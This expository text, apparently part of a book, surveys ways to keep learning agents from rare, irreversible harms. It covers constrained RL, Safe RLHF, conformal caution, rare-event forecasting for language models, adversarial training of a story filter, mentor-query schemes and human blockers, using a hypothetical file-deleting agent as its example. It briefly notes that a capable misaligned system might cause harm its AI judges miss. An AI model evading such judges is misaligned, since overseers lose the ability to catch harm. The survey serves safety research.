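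The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most common way to do this. The agent trains on reward − λ × cost, where λ is a multiplier that acts as the price of harm. After each round of training, the multiplier changes to

max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

so it rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

Suppose the disk agent earns 1 for each deletion, and each loss of records has a cost of 1. As with the fixed penalty, deleting a folder is worth it only when p, the chance of destroying an only copy, is below a threshold, here 1/λ. With λ = 20, the agent deletes folders with p below 5%. The firm allows one loss per 1,000 runs, but the agent causes three, so the average cost is 0.002 over the limit. With η = 10,000, λ rises to 40, and the agent deletes only folders with p below 2.5%. λ keeps rising until losses fall to the limit.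 Han's safety budget used the same kind of multiplier.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked whether each response was safe in 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model and a separate cost model. After three rounds of training, harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for harm, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

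The harm scores in this experiment came from raters' forecasts, but the multiplier would work the same way on a count of records actually lost.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay within the limit, but that was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives more confidence that the average stays within the limit by training against a pessimistic version of the limit and then testing the finished model. But an average can hide rare, severe harm. An agent that causes 1 unit of harm on every run has the same average as one that causes none on 999 runs and 1,000 units on the last.

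In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to limit the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher than a reference model's at the median, the 99th percentile and every other percentile. In their tests, the method's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and comparably helpful. However, their constraint adds up the improvements at percentiles where the new model is better and ignores the percentiles where it is worse. A model could therefore meet the constraint through many small improvements while its worst cases got worse, unless developers gave the highest percentiles most of the weight.

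Averages over time have a similar weakness. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees let a very safe episode cancel out an unsafe one. A learner could break the limit in every second episode and still have zero regret. In their example, driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the episode before.

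This happens in practice because the multiplier reacts late. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found this cycle in simulated robots and reduced it by also making the multiplier respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Müller and colleagues added terms to the objective that damp the cycle. They proved that the total of the violations then grows sublinearly, even when safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones. Their proof covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions, which are much simpler than the case of a language model with access to a file server.

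### Adjusting caution after each outcome

Conformal decision theory uses nearly the same arithmetic but doesn't retrain the agent. The agent has an adjustable setting λ for how cautious it is, and after each action the setting changes to

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and α is the average loss that developers are willing to accept. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, introduced the rule with the opposite sign, so that a larger λ meant bolder decisions. The version here is the one in Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who use it to set how strongly a group of overseers restrains an agent.

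With α = 0.01 and η = 1, a harm with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.99, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. It takes 99 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harm. Adding up all the changes over T actions gives

total loss = αT + (final λ − initial λ)/η

so the average loss can stay above α only if λ keeps rising. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that it can't, because beyond some setting λ_safe the agent is cautious enough to bring its average loss down to α or less within K actions. The total loss is then at most

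αT + (λ_safe − initial λ)/η + K

This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, however bad the agent's forecasts are. In a simulated trading test, the method kept losses at the chosen limit even when the forecasts tended to point the wrong way. The method doesn't guarantee that the agent will accomplish anything, since an agent can stay within the limit by doing nothing.

The guarantee also covers only the average. In another test, a simulated robot had to cross a busy area in recorded footage of pedestrians while keeping an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. A planner that ignored people took under 9 seconds but hit someone, and one that was always cautious never arrived. With large steps η, the conformal method got the robot across in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest step, the robot hit someone even though its average distance was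 3.3 meters, well above the target.

For the disk agent, α = 0.01 permits about 10,000 harms over a million deletions. If deleted files are stored for thirty days and each recovery takes twenty minutes, reversing those harms takes roughly 3,300 hours of staff time, which might be acceptable for a million deletions. Without backups, all 10,000 losses are permanent. The harm rate also tends to rise to the permitted level, because each harmless deletion makes the agent slightly less cautious until losses return. The rule can respond only to reported losses, so if the firm notices half of them, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%.

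Lowering α doesn't fully solve this. Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 10, η is 1 and K is 1. Even if α is zero and λ_safe prevents all harm, the guarantee allows up to 11 harms while the agent learns to be cautious. Starting the agent at a safe setting avoids these harms, but someone has to know that setting before the first loss. A useful limit on the total number of harms requires other methods, such as having the agent ask a supervisor before it acts.

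## Why do rare harms escape learning from experience?

Retraining and adjustable caution both respond to losses that have already happened, and if losses are rare enough, an agent can work for a long time without one. Suppose many organizations use the disk agent. It still earns 1 for each deletion, but one deletion in 100,000 destroys an archive worth 1,000,000, such as a hospital's patient records. The expected loss is 10 per deletion, ten times the gain, so the agent should stop deleting.

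An agent that learns only from its own first 10,000 deletions will probably conclude that deletion is worthwhile. The chance that none of them destroys an archive is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the agent's average reward is then 1. Nearly all the other agents see a single loss, which brings their average down to −99. The true expected reward per deletion is −9. The estimates average out to this value across all agents, but no individual agent's estimate is close to it.

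Over 10 million deletions, the expected number of lost archives is 100, so a developer who pools the logs from every organization will find the problem, most likely within the first 300,000 deletions. Pooling makes post-hoc penalties much more useful for a large service than for a single user, although a hospital still has to lose its records before the problem is found.

### What a run without failures shows

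Testers who see no failures can still work out how high the failure rate might be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

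| Trials without a failure | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

The disk agent breaks even at a loss rate of one in a million, so showing that it is worth using takes about 3 million deletions without a loss. At its actual loss rate, the agent would destroy about 30 archives in a test of that length if the testers ran it on real servers and didn't stop early. Even an agent with a tenth of the break-even loss rate would have about a one-in-four chance of causing a loss during the test.

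Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident, in the same mix of conditions that customers will meet.

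Rarity also slows training with GRPO. With eight runs per group and one deletion per run, only about one group in 12,500 contains a loss.

### Why a network can forget a disaster

Even an agent that has experienced a disaster may not keep avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks, the type of agent that had recently learned to play Atari games. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on stored experiences, often only recent ones.

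Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, new experiences gradually replace the examples of disasters in its stored experience. Training on the new experiences still changes the network's estimates for other situations, including dangerous ones, and no examples remain to keep the estimates for dangerous situations low. Eventually the agent may try the dangerous action again. Keeping every experience doesn't solve this, because disasters become an ever smaller share of what the network trains on. Using a table with a separate entry for each situation would avoid the problem, but there are far too many situations for that to be practical.

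Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. It earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy is to walk right when below some point and left when above it. The deep Q-network found such a policy early on, but with further training it switched to walking right everywhere and kept falling off.

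Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the k states before it go into a permanent store of dangerous states, while earlier states go into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so its examples of danger never become rare. The deep Q-network then trains towards

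reward + best estimated future reward − λ × predicted danger

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Lipton and colleagues proved that with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is how often the best policy enters dangerous states. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 attempts. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the fear model gave only five steps' warning, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a 20-step window instead. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help.

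The results on Atari games varied. In *Asteroids*, the agent with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary agent. In *Freeway*, it learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed. In *Seaquest*, it scored higher but lost lives about as often as the ordinary agent, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that it traded lives for points. More recent work on fear signals includes *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

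A disk agent that had stopped deleting archives could similarly start again if developers kept rewarding it for freeing space. A fear model would make the lesson from each lost archive last longer, and it would warn of the danger before the next deletion. But it needs lost archives to train on, and somebody has to recognize each loss afterwards. Lipton and colleagues' agents lost many lives before they learned, which was acceptable only because they were playing a game.

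### How people learn about rare events

People who learn from experience also tend to neglect rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others could press each of two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for money.

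In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Only 25 students faced each version of each choice, but all six choices differed in the direction expected if students who sampled neglected the rare outcome, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

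The main reason seems to be small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and in 78% of cases they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This follows from basic probability. If people each draw 20 times from a gamble where one outcome has a 10% chance, 39% of them will see that outcome once or never, and 32% will see it three or more times.

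Researchers disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole effect. Fox and Hadar (2006) suggested that it does, while Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond it. Sampling error alone is enough to cause problems for AI oversight, because a supervisor who has approved a thousand harmless deletions cannot tell from that experience whether the loss rate is zero or 1 in 1,000.

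The few learners who meet a rare harm early can make the opposite error. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while a learner who underrates it stops choosing it and never finds out.

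Suppose a safer disk agent destroys an archive only once in 10 million deletions. The expected loss is now 0.1 per deletion, so deletion is worthwhile. If the agent happens to destroy an archive in its first 10,000 deletions, its average falls to about −99 and it stops deleting, so it never makes the roughly one million harmless deletions needed to bring the average back above zero.

Denrell and March found that slower learning or less reliable memory weakens this bias, but also makes agents stick with bad options for longer. Forgetting, which was so harmful in Lipton and colleagues' game, can therefore be useful when the first bad result was bad luck. A permanent record of disasters helps an agent avoid repeating them, but it could also make the agent avoid an option forever because of one unlucky early loss. The agent can't tell from its own experience whether a loss was bad luck without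 more trials, each of which might destroy an archive.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can search for the situations most likely to cause rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. But the search needs examples of failure to guide it, and a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, to build a predictor of how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting situation. They assumed that its later failures would be related to its earlier ones.

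To find a failure, a method by Uesato and colleagues draws many starting situations at random and runs the trained agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent doesn't fail, the method repeats the process. The researchers tested it on a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated human figure, where it meant falling over.

| | Runs to find a failure, random testing (median agent) | Runs to find a failure, guided search (median agent) |
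|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated human figure | 110,000 | 33 |

For the human figure, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing was also bad at comparing agents. Of 50 versions of the figure, 36 never fell during random testing, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable.

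A search that concentrates on dangerous situations finds failures more often than ordinary use would. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, which divides each failure by how many times more often the search chose that situation than it would normally arise, so a failure in a situation chosen 100 times too often counts as one hundredth of a failure. Using this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 runs to estimate the figure's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 runs of random testing. But if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker agents never did, the predictor may steer the search away from those failures.

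Developers can also train on the cases a search finds. If it finds a folder that the disk agent wrongly deletes half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight runs will include both runs that delete the folder and runs that don't, so nearly every group provides a learning signal.

Redwood Research tried this approach, known as adversarial training, on a language task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers had one model continue short stories by a sentence and trained a second model to block any continuation that injured a character. They counted any injury that got past this filter as a catastrophe. After initial training, they attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it each time. Contractors first wrote examples that the filter missed, then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those, and finally contractors used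 a tool that highlighted words that influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

The training made the filter's failures harder to find. Contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find one with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But a test on about 100,000 random story excerpts showed no improvement. The filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious excerpts both before and after the training, and one intermediate version missed 3. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that with so few misses, a real improvement would have been hard to detect. Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold that also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This did little damage to the stories because the first model could write another sentence, but a disk agent that refused a quarter of safe deletions would be noticeably less useful.

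Contractors tended to find borderline injuries, while the researchers found more serious ones when they attacked the filter themselves. An hour's failed search is therefore evidence only about those searchers and their methods.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

A search shows that a failure is possible, but some failures need such unusual circumstances that they will never occur in practice. Since 2025, researchers have become better at estimating how often rare failures will occur in language models.

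A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query it refuses in one test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

Suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ probability. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues found that many harmful behaviors roughly follow this pattern. They fit the pattern to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

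Researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of numbers of queries, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler forecast based on the whole set of test queries was too low 72% of the time.

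These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer required a lot of sampling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to make that broader estimate with far fewer samples. Like Uesato and colleagues, they use a less safe version of the system under test, but they create it deliberately. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from the altered model, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give them. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that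 rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a model once per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering one of 25 ordinary rewordings of it. The method requires access to the model's internals. The experiments covered only single answers from models without extended reasoning, so they don't yet establish how often an agent will take a harmful action over a long task.

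*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probabilities of still rarer events, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often find none and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's method instead breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It generates many possible internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the event, generates new states near them and repeats. If one state in ten is kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. They tested the method only on very small models, and the event was the choice of a particular next token.

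Their method was usually more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when underestimates were much worse. For the disk agent, an underestimate can do more damage than an overestimate. At the original loss rate of 1 in 100,000, an estimate more than ten times too low would lead the developer to release an agent that loses 9 per deletion on average. For the safer agent, with a rate of 1 in 10 million, an estimate more than ten times too high would lead the developer to withhold it and forgo an average gain of only 0.9 per deletion.

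Developers can now check such forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. But the method's threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior is about 0.003%, three times the disk agent's original loss rate.

### A search needs a description of the harm

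All these methods provide information about harm without waiting for a real user to suffer it. They require computing time and human labor, and testers must specify in advance what counts as a failure. Uesato and colleagues could define a fall by the height of the figure's head. Ziegler and colleagues needed a definition of injury and contractors to apply it. Angell and colleagues used language models to judge the answers. They warn that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause harm that a judge wouldn't recognize.

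To test the disk agent, developers could build simulated servers, keep a list of the files that have no second copy, and search for folders that the agent wrongly deletes. The search would probably find the accounting firm's problem before any client lost records. But it wouldn't reveal that the agent sometimes moves confidential files to a public folder, unless someone had thought to count that as a failure. Harms that have never occurred anywhere are even harder to include in such a test.

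## What can a learner do when an error cannot be undone?

Testers can let the disk agent fail as often as they like on simulated servers. A real server will have folders that nobody simulated, and some of the agent's errors there will be permanent. A catastrophe is an irreversible error so bad that even one is unacceptable, so average performance is a poor measure of safety. An agent that avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability on each step has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. For a 99% chance, the risk on each step can be at most about 1 in 100,000.

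Most guarantees in online learning, including Christiano's target of ρk√T, concern only the average. Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe on each step is 1/√T, which shrinks as the number of steps T grows. With 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With a million steps, the risk per step falls to 0.1%, but survival is even less likely. The total risk goes to zero only if the risk per step falls faster than 1/T.

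### Why the agent can't just try everything

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then it's too late to change, so no learning method does better than choosing at random.

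A more lenient standard requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets this standard because every action there is equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this standard is too demanding in a dangerous world. The theorem covers any agent guaranteed to meet the standard in every environment that a computer could simulate. It assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any event that the agent keeps having a real chance to cause will eventually happen, including its own destruction. The agent can escape destruction only if it stops having real chances to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that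 can no longer do anything that might destroy it has lost much of its ability to act.

The proof relies on a possibility that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the disk agent has run an unfamiliar cleanup script ten times, with poor results. Everything it has seen is consistent with a server on which an eleventh run would make every later reward maximal, so an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal on that server must eventually run the script again. The same argument applies to the twelfth run and every run after it. If every run carries some fixed risk of destroying the server and the agent with it, one of them eventually will.

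The theorem doesn't predict when the destruction will come, and an agent can avoid it by giving up the guarantee. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either never gives a reward, which the agent at first considers 50% likely, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The uncertain action is worth trying at the start, but if the agent tries it on step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 99%, and another try is likely to lose more reward than it gains. The agent stops exploring and may miss the better action forever. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

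### Asking a mentor

An agent that won't try everything needs another source of information about which actions are dangerous. The most direct source is a mentor, a supervisor the agent can ask what to do before it acts. If the firm's administrator knows which folders have no second copy, the disk agent can learn this from the administrator without losing any of them. But an agent that asks about every folder saves the administrator no work, so it should need less help over time.

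Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned these two demands into a mathematical model. On each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

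The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. As T grows, both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor should go to zero. The agent never observes μ, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar situations. The model therefore assumes "local generalization". If m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, then for any other situation x′

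|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is then nearly as safe as asking again. The constant L determines how quickly copying becomes less safe as the cases become less alike.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that asks the mentor on a share of steps that goes to zero, there are problems in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their construction has two actions, and each situation is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections and a coin toss decides which action is right in each, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks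 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The mentor in this construction follows no pattern that anyone could learn. The positive theorem in the same paper excludes such mentors. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, in which mistakes do no lasting harm. (Formally, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how freely a class can produce arbitrary patterns of answers.)

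The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has recommended the action the agent is about to take. This limits the harm from each mistake, because an action that was right in a nearby situation can't be much worse than the right one here. Plaut and colleagues set the distance threshold so that the number of mistakes times the harm from each goes to zero.

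The share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share after a million steps is 10% if n is 1 and 72% if n is 10.

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are judged on the same sequence of situations, and survival is the only goal. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues let actions determine which situations come next, with no resets, and also require the agent to earn reward. The mentor and the agent start from the same place, but their situations can then differ. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows on every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe in the simpler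 model. Roughly, a wrong move can spoil at most T steps, so a 1% total chance of a wrong move over 10,000 steps gives an expected loss of about 100, or 0.01 per step.

This result may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with unlimited situations and irreversible errors. The guarantee is still far from practical use. With n = 10, the share of questions falls to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps, again ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with existing data, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. For example, the accounting firm could use logs of its administrator's cleanups.

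### Declining to act

One person can't supervise every deployed agent, and some agents will have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation, whose distance from a central point measures how unfamiliar it is. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is worthwhile at the central point and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

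A short proof shows why such an agent needs to be cautious. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that commits on its first step, whatever the situation, then has an infinite expected loss from that step alone. Many standard algorithms also commit without regard to the situation, because they begin by trying every option once.

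Caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose L is 1, the agent has 1,000 steps, and every situation lies at distance 1,000. Committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − 1,000 = −999, with equal probability, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining. If it ever commits, it has a 50% chance of losing 999 on its first attempt, and if it never commits, it has a 50% chance of forgoing 1,000. Its average regret is about 500 either way, or half a point per step. More steps don't help if the distance grows at the same rate.

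When at least some situations are familiar, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm makes the average regret go to zero. It always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative. The agent still learns from real harm, but only where the harm can't be very large. Farther out, it uses unfamiliarity as a crude predictor of danger.

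The allowed distance grows with T, so an agent that expects to work longer takes bigger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. This may be reasonable for a firm's money, but it's a poor fit for a hospital's patient records, which later successes can't restore.

### Assuming the worst

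An agent can also build caution into its beliefs about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates these probabilities as it learns. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case across those models. It lets a mentor choose instead when the mentor's policy looks much better than this, or when every option is worth nothing in the worst case.

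Cohen and Hutter proved that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. For any such event, they imagine a double of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits the double as well as it fits the true model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the double in its set of world models. Because the double predicts no reward after the event, the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

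The probability that the agent breaks the precedent at some point in its life is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is its initial belief in the double divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping this probability below 1% takes a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w and so reduce the pessimism required.

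This theorem requires no list of harms. If the mentor can be trusted never to make confidential files public, a sufficiently pessimistic disk agent probably won't either, even if nobody thought to mention it. But the protection lasts only until the event first happens, and the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. The calculation is also intractable for all but very simple sets of models. In a blog post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and he doubts how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. Almost any deletion is unprecedented in some way, so such an agent might keep asking the mentor for a very long time.

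Infra-Bayesianism is a related theory that is meant to work even when the true world is not among the agent's models. It separates uncertainty that the agent can express as a probability from uncertainty that it can't, and assumes the worst case for the second kind. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version. In their trap experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one with a 70% chance of earning 1 point and the other with a 30% chance. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% option also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points.

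An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky rather than safe. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse of the two possibilities. The researchers compared the agents in settings where nearly all worlds were risky and in settings where nearly all were safe.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
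|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did just as well as one that assumed the worst, so the advantage of assuming the worst is that it protects against a bad initial guess. In mostly safe worlds, this protection lowered the score by about 39 points in a typical run and prevented a catastrophe in about 15 runs out of 1,000. That is roughly 2,600 points lost per catastrophe avoided, although the penalty for each catastrophe was only 1,000. The caution is worthwhile there only if the score understates how bad a catastrophe is.

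The experiment is a toy problem in which the agent's actions don't change its situation. The designers also told the agent what a trap would look like and that one might exist, so the test provides little evidence about how it would handle dangers missing from all of its models. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the payoff probabilities could change at every step, possibly under an opponent's control. The infra-Bayesian agent stuck with the option whose worst case was better, and it would have done so however often the other option paid off. This is sensible if there is an opponent, but otherwise the agent gives up reward needlessly.

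### Letting a person block dangerous actions

A supervisor can also watch the agent and step in without being asked. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with this approach on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for the attempt. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over for the rest of training.

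Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some events as catastrophes. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, it was shooting one's own barriers; and in *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the human and then by the Blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well.

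For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong* the cause was the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker made this forgetting harmless because it continued to monitor the agent's actions.

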